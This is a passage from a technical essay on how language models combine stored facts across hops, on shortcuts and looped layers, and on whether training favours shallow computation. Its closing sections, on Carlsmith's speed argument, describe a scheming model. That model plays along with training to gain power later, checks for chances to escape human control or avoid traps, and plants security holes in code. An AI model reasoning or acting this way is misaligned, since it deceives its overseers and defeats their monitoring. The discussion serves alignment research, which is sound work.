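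These tests show what the upper layers do, but a retraining experiment gives better evidence that lack of practice causes their failures. The researchers took the finished model and trained only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. Instead of words, these layers received the hidden states that the model forms for each entity and relation after layer 5. This training included no two-hop answers from the failing tests, yet accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially. The upper layers could evidently learn these lookups, but the ordinary training data had never required them to.

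This also suggests another explanation for the editing experiments on GPT-J, in which the model usually used an edited fact as the first hop but almost never as the second. Editing early layers leaves the upper layers unchanged, much as training on an isolated fact does.

### Layers that run more than once

Looping, which may explain GPT-6 Astra's scores, should help if the problem is that the lower layers store facts that the upper layers lack. In the looped version of the eight-layer model, the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so both hops use the same weights.

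This works only if the hidden state for Lennon after the first run resembles what those layers receive when his name is in the prompt. Sharing the weights seems to force this resemblance. In the looped model, the bridge entity's state after layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state of the entity's own token after layer 1, compared with about zero in the ordinary model.

The looped model's high scores on IO and OO questions call for some caution. An appendix to the paper gives 80 percent for OI and 60 percent for OO, compared with 97 and 84 percent in the main text, and doesn't explain the difference. A version based on Llama's architecture reached 83 percent on IO and 54 percent on OO. All these scores are still far above the ordinary model's, which are near zero.

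Simply training the upper layers on single facts is a less effective remedy. In another experiment, the researchers regularly trained the top four layers on all single facts, using the input vectors for the entity and relation. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on IO questions, but fell from over 80 percent to about 6 percent on OI questions and reached only 4 percent on OO questions. Training the two halves of the network separately on the single facts raised accuracy to 25 percent on OI questions and 15 percent on OO questions. So the upper layers need the facts, but the model also has to represent an entity the same way whether it has read the name or worked it out.

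Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested a block of four layers that runs one, two, four or eight times. Their data had the same dimensions, and their hardest test required combining two isolated facts. A model that ran the block once never succeeded. With two runs it succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model stayed at zero however long it trained. Its computation is as deep as two runs of the block, so the shared weights must account for the difference.

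Kohli and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model resolves the bridge entity too late. They detected the bridge entity from layer 5 in questions built from practised facts, but only from layer 7, when almost no layers remain, in questions built from isolated facts. Late resolution probably contributes to the failure, but it can't fully explain it. In the IO test above, the first fact was practised, so the model should have resolved the bridge entity in time, but it still failed.

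The looped model also learned from real facts, reaching 79 percent accuracy on IO questions and 66 percent on OO. The facts came from a dense part of Wikidata with about 15,000 entities, centred on the 100 best-connected people, and the researchers limited how often any one answer could follow a pair of relations. They chose this subset because it has many combinations per fact, which ordinary text may not offer. Other researchers reached nearly 100 percent on OO questions by a different method, training models to write out the bridge entity.

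### What longer chains cost

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data a model needs to answer questions with two, three and four hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on simple English profiles of invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as who the instructor of Jennifer's instructor is. The training set included all the single facts and a growing number of questions, and success meant answering at least 80 percent of new questions correctly. The table covers the larger of their two datasets, which has 500 people and 20 relations.

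| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The model's accuracy on new four-hop questions jumped from 6.3 percent with one million training questions to 100 percent with two million. The number of training questions needed rose about tenfold with each added hop, which Yao and colleagues describe as exponential growth. This estimate rests on only three points, and the researchers tried only certain amounts of training data. However, the smaller dataset shows the same trend, with five times the base amount needed for three hops and twenty times for four.

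The number of relations that can follow one another seems to drive this growth. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the model succeeded with the base amount of data. They conclude that the number of combinations matters more than the number of facts in a chain. But the restriction may also make the task easier by removing the need for four lookups. If the first two relations never change, a model can learn a direct link from each starting person to the person two steps away.

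The number of layers a model needs grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of hops. The model finds each intermediate person in a later layer than the one before. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound that suggests no ordinary transformer can avoid this growth. Training on easier questions before harder ones reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew. Mixing easy and hard questions helped only a little.

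A looped model learns longer chains much more easily once it has learned short ones. Kohli and colleagues trained theirs on progressively longer chains, with 15,000 chains of each length. When the number of loops varied during training, the model needed more than 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. Ordinary models of up to 24 layers did worse on the same training schedule than looped models of the same effective depth. Chains of three or four hops may therefore be hard to learn mainly for models that have to learn each hop in separate layers.

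Looped models can also answer questions with more hops than those in their training data. One model, trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 hops, answered 19-hop questions when Kohli and colleagues ran it for more loops at test time. Too many loops made its predictions worse, an effect they call overthinking.

Invented facts don't rule out every shortcut, because the way researchers generate the data can create new ones, as Kohli and colleagues discovered in an early version of this experiment. Models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. To check, the researchers took a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from another question. Almost all the effect came from the last few relations in the chain. Those relations nearly determined the answer, so the model had learned to ignore most of the question. The researchers then rebuilt the data so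 that every entity has every relation and no two entities have the same value for the same relation. With this change, the last few relations in a chain no longer reveal the answer.

### Teaching invented facts to pretrained models

Small models trained from scratch may be a poor guide to large ones trained on much of the internet. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tests invented facts on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The researchers made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned the models on all the single facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 chains, they also trained on the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

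All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they scored at chance. Llama and Qwen assigned hardly more probability to the right answer than to one picked at random from the test set.

We would expect this from the small-scale experiments. The second facts of the test chains were isolated, because the models had learned where Hay was born, for example, but had never used that fact as a second hop. Even within the 450 chains, the data also contained only 0.5 combinations per single fact, compared with 7.2 in the eight-layer model's training. According to the paper, this may have given the models too little incentive to compose.

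The researchers also reasoned that if facts were spread evenly over the layers and their order were the only obstacle, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and two-hop accuracy would be around 50 percent. To put the facts in the right order, they trained Llama to store first facts in layers 0 to 12 and second facts in layers 12 to 24. Its test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This is evidence against a purely positional explanation, though training one group of layers at a time also damaged the model's recall of the single facts.

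Adding a training term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either. The model learned to represent the entity there for the training chains but not for the test chains. One version of the term used the direction that makes the model output the entity's name as its target. The same target also failed when Shi varied the form of the bridge entity.

The models did better when only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and asked who created her favourite language or when it first appeared. Across 63 types of question, the model answered about 20 percent correctly without writing out any steps. It knew the real second fact in about 65 percent of cases, so it combined the two facts in roughly three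 in ten of the cases where it could have. The researchers consider shortcuts impossible here, which is nearly right, but in one of their examples a surname like Virtanen could hint at the person's country of birth, Finland.

The researchers were surprised by the difference between the two experiments and couldn't explain it. A plausible explanation is that Llama had already practised using facts about Scala as second hops in pretraining, in texts that mention the language indirectly. An invented first fact would then be harmless, as in the OI test. If so, Llama should mostly fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second fact, but the researchers didn't test this.

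### How much the results vary between runs

The same study found above-chance accuracy when both invented facts appeared in one training document. In a harder version, each document also contained three unrelated chains, and accuracy averaged about 5 percent over three random seeds. Another researcher reran this version with a different seed and got about 25 percent. The original team replied that results vary widely between seeds, and that some runs may reinforce a circuit that composes the facts while others reinforce memorisation.

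Even the higher score is hard to interpret, because a model that remembered the four cities in the document and picked one at random would also be right 25 percent of the time. The researchers agreed that they should have compared their results with this kind of guessing.

Kohli and colleagues saw similar variation in much smaller models. They trained five models with a standard weight initialisation, changing only the seed. One gained nothing from extra loops at test time, another improved steadily, and the other three improved to varying degrees but then got worse. Initialising each block to leave its input unchanged made the results more consistent. An average over three seeds can therefore describe behaviour that few individual runs show.

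### Two-hop text in pretraining

Fine-tuning might be the wrong stage to teach composition. Karmim and colleagues tried teaching it during pretraining instead, using text about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, a friend and an enemy. Half appeared only in ordinary biographies. For the other half, the text also combined facts, either leaving out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") or naming it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of this second half and tested them on the rest.

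Two-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent for people who had appeared only in biographies, whichever of the nine text mixtures was used. For people in the other half, it reached 76 percent with the best mixture. Text that always named the bridge entity left accuracy at 2 percent, while text that omitted it raised accuracy to 54 percent in English and 71 percent in a compact format of labelled triplets. The model apparently has to practise reaching the answer without seeing the bridge entity. A Llama-style model gave the same results.

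Karmim and colleagues conclude that models must see combined facts in pretraining to be able to compose facts. But the people in the test had appeared in the same kind of pretraining text, so the models may have memorised answers, such as that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. The researchers themselves suspect that the text taught associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

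One of their own results strengthens this suspicion. The best model correctly answered 60 percent of the test questions for which it knew both single facts, compared with 76 percent of all test questions. With the triplet format, the figures were 51 and 71 percent. If the figures are drawn from the same test questions, the models did better when they got at least one of the single facts wrong. We would expect the opposite from composition, since it requires both facts, so many of those correct answers were probably factual shortcuts.

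Additional ordinary pretraining doesn't obviously teach composition either. The largest transformers in *Physics of Language Models* did little better than guess even with both facts in the prompt, although they cost about $100,000 each to train and matched strong models on standard benchmarks. The paper tested them before any later training and recommends adding simple examples of such reasoning to the pretraining data well before training reaches a trillion tokens.

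Frontier models do much better than this would suggest, with Gemini 3 Pro answering 60 percent of Greenblatt's two-hop questions. Practice may explain some of the difference, since large models train on far more text, and a fact about a famous entity probably serves as a second hop in many sentences. This would also fit the SOCRATES results, in which the best models did well when the bridge entity was a country and badly when it was a year, since texts often go from a country to its capital or currency but rarely from a year to something else.

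Greenblatt's questions are harder to explain this way. Texts often state that radon is element 86, but hardly any can have referred to the 86 as someone's age at death. If a model could use a fact in the second hop only after training on it in that position, as in the eight-layer model, Gemini should have failed on most of these questions. Either training on other phrases that refer to the number 86 also helps here, or the largest models have learned a more general way to use stored facts that none of the ordinary small models have.

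## Do shortcuts show a pressure toward shallow computation?

Models learn shortcuts easily, but they usually need special data or a special design to combine stored facts reliably. One explanation is that training favours computation with few sequential steps, so a model learns a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono rather than the longer route through John Lennon. The same preference might work against other computation that takes extra steps, including the reasoning a model would need to scheme. Factual shortcuts would then be evidence for the speed argument, but this inference depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

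### The speed argument

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a detailed version of the speed argument. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and he draws partly on analyses by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A schemer, in his sense, is a model that does well in training as a way of gaining power later. It has to do reasoning that other models can skip:

- It has to work out that doing well in training serves its longer-term goal.
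- It has to check, often and accurately, whether it has a real chance to escape human control or whether humans have set a trap.
- If it also sabotages work before it escapes, for example by putting security holes into code, it has to get away with it.

This reasoning could count against schemers in two ways. It could use up computation that would otherwise earn a better score in training, or the training algorithm could favour quick computation even when the scores are equal. Factual shortcuts bear mainly on the second possibility. The shortcut and the two-step computation both give the answer "Yoko Ono", so a better score on that question can't explain why a model learned one and not the other.

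A pressure toward simplicity has the opposite effect and favors scheming. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with an unusually simple goal. In a toy comparison by Hubinger, the candidate models have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in the complexity of their goals. The outcome then depends on whether speed or simplicity matters more.

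Carlsmith roughly estimates both. He imagines a model with 1,000 layers that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and supposes that deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, or 0.1 percent. To estimate simplicity, he supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a schemer that didn't need one of them in its goal would save at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters. He finds it strange to expect this saving to outweigh the proportionally larger use of steps.

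Carlsmith has serious doubts about this calculation. It may not apply to a model that runs some layers repeatedly, does the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remembers its decision from one input to the next. The differences in speed and simplicity could also be negligible compared with the effects of ordinary choices such as when to stop training. They matter only if training has little slack, meaning that it optimises hard enough for a difference of 0.1 percent to affect which model it produces. His best guess is that the speed penalty exceeds the simplicity benefit, but he doesn't find either argument very strong.

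### From shortcuts to schemers

An argument from factual shortcuts to the speed argument needs four premises:

1. The shortcut and hop-by-hop composition both fit the training data.
2. The shortcut needs fewer steps in sequence.
3. Training produced the shortcut for that reason.
4. The same preference acts on other computation with extra steps, including a schemer's reasoning about its situation.

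Both routes fit the data in small models trained on invented facts. In the grokking experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model answered over 99 percent of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had never answered more than 9.2 percent of the new ones correctly. It took about fifty times as long to answer nearly all the new questions, and it kept answering the training questions correctly throughout. The model therefore fitted the training data with memorised answers and later with a composing circuit.

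This is less clear in a large pretrained model, where the shortcut may be the only route available. If the upper layers hold no copy of Lennon's marriage, or the first hop finishes too late, the model has no working route through Lennon, so training can't have favored the shortcut over it.

Even small models may not rely purely on a shortcut before grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, on data like the training data, models that have not yet grokked follow the same reasoning path as those that have. It describes grokking as the gradual integration of memorised facts into an existing reasoning structure. But Wang and colleagues found that the state representing the bridge entity had very little influence on the answer before grokking. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different architectures, with shared parameters in the models in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*.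 If the composing path can exist from the start, a model that fails on new questions isn't necessarily using a shallower computation.

### Four costs

"Shallow" and "fast" can refer to several costs, and a factual shortcut doesn't save on all of them.

| Cost | Factual shortcut | Hop-by-hop composition |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | One lookup | Two lookups, one after the other |
| Total computation | One full forward pass | One full forward pass |
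| Stored parameters | One entry for every combination | Up to two copies of every single fact |
| Rarity in the training text | The combination itself must appear often enough | Both facts must appear, and the second usually needs practice as a second hop |

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token, so the shortcut doesn't reduce total computation. If a model finds Yoko Ono at layer 10, layers 11 to 32 still run.

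Rarity affects how a model learns a route, not how the route runs. Texts about "Imagine" often mention Ono, so a model that learns to link them predicts those texts better. The direct link would be useful even if using more layers had no disadvantage. This fits the results of Ju and colleagues, whose edited models kept old answers most persistently when the source and answer entities often appeared together in Wikipedia. The models of Karmim and colleagues almost never combined facts about a person if the pretraining text hadn't done so, although combining them took no more layers than for other people.

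### Do shortcut answers settle earlier?

The claim that shortcuts need fewer steps sounds obvious, since one lookup is shorter than two. We could test it with prediction depth, the layer from which a model's answer no longer changes. Let ŷ be the top-ranked token when a researcher applies a lens to the last token's hidden state after layer k, and L the number of layers. Then

$$\text{prediction depth} = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}^{\,k} = \hat{y}^{\,L} \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

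For example, suppose the top token on the Imagine prompt is "the" up to layer 14, "John" from layer 15 to 20, and "Yoko" from layer 21 to 32. The prediction depth is 21. If shortcuts are shallower, questions a model answers by a direct link should have a lower prediction depth than comparable questions it answers by composition.

No published study seems to have made this comparison. The closest result is in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often the top token at each layer already matched the model's final prediction. Tokens that required recalling a fact settled at about layer 15, while function words such as "the" and "of" settled at about layer 5. When a fact had several tokens, the later ones settled earlier than the first, because the first token makes the rest easier to guess. This supports the idea that easy predictions settle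 earlier, but it doesn't separate memorised two-hop answers from composed ones.

A fair comparison would need pairs of questions with the same kind of answer and similarly famous entities, because a model may become confident sooner about any well-known answer. The choice of lens would also matter. The tuned lens, which Gupta and colleagues used, can show an answer that later layers have not yet computed, while the logit lens can miss an answer that is present in another form.

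Even a clear difference in prediction depth would not show that shortcuts use fewer serial steps. A direct link stored in the upper layers takes one lookup, but its answer settles late. Prediction depth also partly measures confidence, because an answer with a large lead will stay on top through the remaining layers however the model found it.

### What ordinary training penalises

Suppose that shortcuts do take fewer steps. Training would still need some way to favour them for that reason. Ordinary pretraining minimises something close to

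$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to each actual next token. The second is weight decay, which penalises large weights θ. Neither term depends on how many layers a computation passes through, so neither directly penalises a model for finding Yoko Ono in two steps.

Training may indirectly penalize computation in late layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that hidden states grow in magnitude as each layer adds to them. A late layer therefore needs larger weights than an early one to change a state's direction by the same amount, and weight decay discourages large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the hidden state dropped sharply around the middle of the network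 and rose again only in the last few layers. Such a penalty might make a second hop in the upper layers harder to learn, but Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether it makes models prefer shortcuts.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that weight decay, overall, favours composition over memorised answers. When they increased it, their models switched from memorised answers to composition sooner. The composing circuit uses more layers, so if weight decay mainly penalised depth, increasing it should have delayed the switch. They attribute the result to storage, since the composing circuit has fewer facts to store.

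Shortcuts can also persist because composition is hard to learn. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained very small models that stayed "trapped" in memorising each two-hop answer separately, although they would have performed better by composing. The researchers suggest that a model may struggle to learn composition while it is still weak at either hop.

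The trapped models scored worse than they could have. In the speed argument, by contrast, the schemer and its rival both do well in training, and speed determines which one training favors.

### A storage example

Suppose a model has to learn about 1,000 people, each with 20 relations to others, such as spouse, boss and teacher. That gives 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 single facts. A two-hop question combines a person with two relations, so there are up to 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 such questions. A model that composes in one pass needs the facts in its lower layers for the first hop and again in its upper layers for the second, so it stores 40,000 items.

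We can turn these counts into approximate model sizes. Picking one of 1,000 people takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier finding that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter, although their own models managed only about 1.6 on single facts. At 2 bits, and ignoring everything except the facts, the requirements are:

| What the model stores | Items | Bits | Parameters |
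|---|---|---|---|
| Each single fact once | 20,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Each single fact twice | 40,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Every two-hop answer | 400,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Composition therefore needs a tenth of the storage, but the shortcut is faster. Small models eventually switch to composition when they see enough combinations, as we would expect if storage mattered more than speed in training. If speed mattered most, models trained on this kind of data should keep using memorised answers.

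Experiments by Johnston and colleagues support the middle row for models that answer in one pass. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations and 4 other attributes. They calculated how much information each model must have stored to reach its accuracy, under different assumptions about how it answered. The assumption that models store each fact twice fitted the limit of 2 bits per parameter far better than the alternatives. When the models wrote out the bridge entity, the results suggested that they stored each fact only once.

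Johnston and colleagues don't consider this conclusive because they had to test the storage limit and the method of answering together. They also failed to find the bridge entity with trained probes, even in models whose storage and performance on new questions both suggested composition.

The storage advantage depends on how many combinations appear in the training text, because a model needs to store only those. Suppose only 10,000 of the 400,000 combinations appear, or 0.5 per single fact, as in the public question set 2WikiMultiHopQA. A memorising model stores 20,000 single facts and 10,000 combinations, or 30,000 items. A composing model needs the 20,000 facts and a second copy of each fact that serves as a second hop. If the combinations are random, about 7,900 facts serve as second hops, for a total of about 27,900 items. The two totals are nearly equal, so storage puts almost no pressure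 on the model to compose.

Much ordinary text may be like this, with a few combinations repeated often and most never stated. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of combinations to single facts determined how soon composition appeared, while the total amount of data made little difference. With 18 combinations per fact, the model answered 96.7 percent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. The depth needed for a two-hop answer was the same at every ratio, so a preference for less depth can't explain the difference in timing.

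### A limit on depth and a preference for less of it

A transformer can't perform more steps in sequence than its layers allow. This limit on depth is undisputed. A stronger claim is that training favours the shallower of two computations even when both fit within the layers.

If a shortage of layers is the only cause of shortcuts, a model with spare layers should be able to make the second hop, and adding layers should make longer chains possible. If training favors shallow computation, shortcuts should persist even when layers are plentiful. The three models tested by Detkov and colleagues could follow three hops through facts in the prompt, but often failed to combine two facts from memory. They evidently had enough layers for two steps, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain the failures. A preference for shallow computation could explain them, but the second fact could also be stored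 only in the early layers, where the model can't use it after finding the bridge entity.

Studies of how models use their layers should help here. Csordás and colleagues gave each layer an importance e, based on how much skipping it changed the model's computation for later tokens, and combined the values into a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}$$

A higher score means that the later layers matter more. If four layers have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and if the order is reversed, it is 3. Csordás and colleagues expected the score to rise with the number of hops in *MQuAKE* questions and with the difficulty of mathematics problems. It didn't rise with either, and they conclude that the models weren't building on intermediate results.

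The conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The study used only 20 random examples for each number of hops or difficulty level, and the model may have got some of them wrong or answered them by a shortcut. The analysis of an individual two-hop prompt was also less clear than the one for arithmetic. The experiments that swapped Texas for California, and spiders for ants, show directly that some models do use intermediate results.

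A flat depth score is also poor evidence for a bias toward shallow computation. A model with that bias should use fewer layers for easy questions, but Csordás and colleagues found that the computation had about the same depth whatever the difficulty. When they predicted the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter version, layers at the same relative position matched best. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers rather than finish early.

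In small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use more depth. Training can therefore produce deeper computation for harder steps, at least when the data require it.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) looks at the question again with a more controlled task. The prompts are short family stories with 2 to 10 relations. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to say what Elizabeth is to Michael. Each answer is a single token, which avoids the averaging over a long answer that Csordás and colleagues had to do. The stories state all the relations, so the task tests composition but not the recall of stored facts.

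The evidence from pretrained models was limited. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Activation patching suggested that models generally started to combine information from different tokens earlier when the story was longer, which leaves more layers for combining it.

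Phi-4-Reasoning also showed why prediction depth can mislead. On ten-hop stories, the logit lens found the right answer in its middle layers up to 50 percent of the time, but the final output was right only about 10 percent of the time. The last layers often replaced the answer with a row of underscores, perhaps partly because the prompt was not in the model's usual format. By the definition above, the answer in those cases settled very late, although the reasoning had finished much earlier.

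Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, with a loss that depended only on the answer. When they trained all the weights, the models used much more of their depth to combine information, and the answers to harder stories appeared in later layers. Training only the attention weights had a weaker effect. In both cases, the models used more layers for harder stories. This is fairly direct evidence against a general pressure toward shallow computation, because the models could have learned to make shallower guesses but instead learned to use more layers where they helped.

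The fully trained models gained this extra depth but lost their general ability to write text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The models with only their attention weights trained kept both abilities. Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to preserve general language ability limits which layers are free for extra reasoning. If so, a second hop in a large language model competes for layers with the model's other computations, which could make shortcuts more common even if training did not favor them.

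### How much unwritten reasoning fits in one pass

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed opaque serial depth to measure the limit itself. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that doesn't pass through something a human can read, such as a written token.

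The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes 4 because it also has to add four numbers, which takes 2 steps when they are added in pairs. The output takes 3, for a total of 9. Additions done at the same time don't increase the depth, so the measure distinguishes long chains of reasoning from large amounts of parallel work.

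The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so any particular circuit gives only an upper bound on the depth. The definition also needs a limit on the circuit's size, because otherwise a table of every possible input and its answer would count as very shallow, however much reasoning it took to work out the answers. A memorised two-hop answer is a small version of such a table, and it reduces depth by using more storage.

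Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule for what counts as readable and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496 steps, or 78 per layer. They found that no open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 steps, and that the figure has grown slowly in recent years.

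These numbers don't measure how much reasoning a model does. Two models with identical architectures get the same value from the formula even if one composes facts and the other memorises every answer. So a low opaque serial depth can rule out a long chain of unwritten reasoning, but a high one doesn't show that the model does such reasoning.

The limit on depth can also change. A looped transformer's depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. If a model feeds its hidden states back to itself without writing anything readable, its computation gets deeper with each step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that GPT-6 Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Extra depth might therefore explain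 part of Astra's improvement at answering without written reasoning. If so, shortcuts that arise because a model runs out of layers may become rarer as depth grows, while those that come from frequent associations in text may not.

### Extra steps in a schemer's reasoning

The last premise extends the preference from factual questions to a schemer's reasoning. In Carlsmith's estimate, the model has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps, or up to ten per layer, so the ten steps needed to decide to play along with training would fit in a single layer. Factual lookups seem to take many more layers. In the models studied by Biran and colleagues, the answer to a two-hop question appeared on average about 4 to 9 layers after the bridge entity. If each of the schemer's ten steps took that many layers, the decision would take 40 to 90 layers, or 4 to 9 percent of the network.

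This would make the speed penalty much larger than Carlsmith's 0.1 percent, but it comes from a comparison that may not hold. Deciding to cooperate in training isn't obviously like ten factual lookups, and the model could do its ordinary work at the same time in other parts of each layer. The extra reasoning would lower the model's score only if it displaced something useful. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of the layers mostly refines the prediction of the next token. Those layers still affect the output, but they may have some room for other work.

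A model that reasons in writing can also spread the steps over many tokens, as it does when it writes out the bridge entity. Its depth limit then matters much less, but humans can read the intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this readability as the main safety benefit of limited depth, because a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. The benefit comes from the depth limit, so it would exist even if training had no preference for shallow computation.

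Developers could also deliberately create a preference for shallow computation, for example by giving models less time or computation for each task. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger is pessimistic about this approach because larger models have more computation available, which he expects to favour simple algorithms that take longer to run.

The two-hop experiments also give little reason to expect simplicity to outweigh speed in the case of scheming, a result that would favour schemers. In the experiments, the longer computation won because it needed far less storage. Composition saved nine tenths of the storage in the example, whereas Carlsmith puts the saving from a simpler goal at no more than a millionth of the model's parameters.

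A preference for shortcuts might even reduce the computation that scheming requires. Carlsmith notes that a model may not need to work out from scratch each time that it should do well in training. It could store the conclusion and reuse it, just as a model can store the link from Imagine to Yoko Ono. The extra reasoning would then take some storage but add almost no depth. He adds that training might fix the stored conclusion in place and remove the goals that first led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

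Whether a model has a chance to escape is harder to store in advance, because the answer depends on the situation. The model would have to examine new evidence each time, and Carlsmith expects this to take a lot of computation when humans monitor it closely and set traps. Experiments on stored facts provide little evidence about this kind of reasoning. A closer test would use a task in which a model can answer most inputs directly but occasionally has to check a changing condition first. It would measure whether further training removes the check when the check doesn't affect the score.
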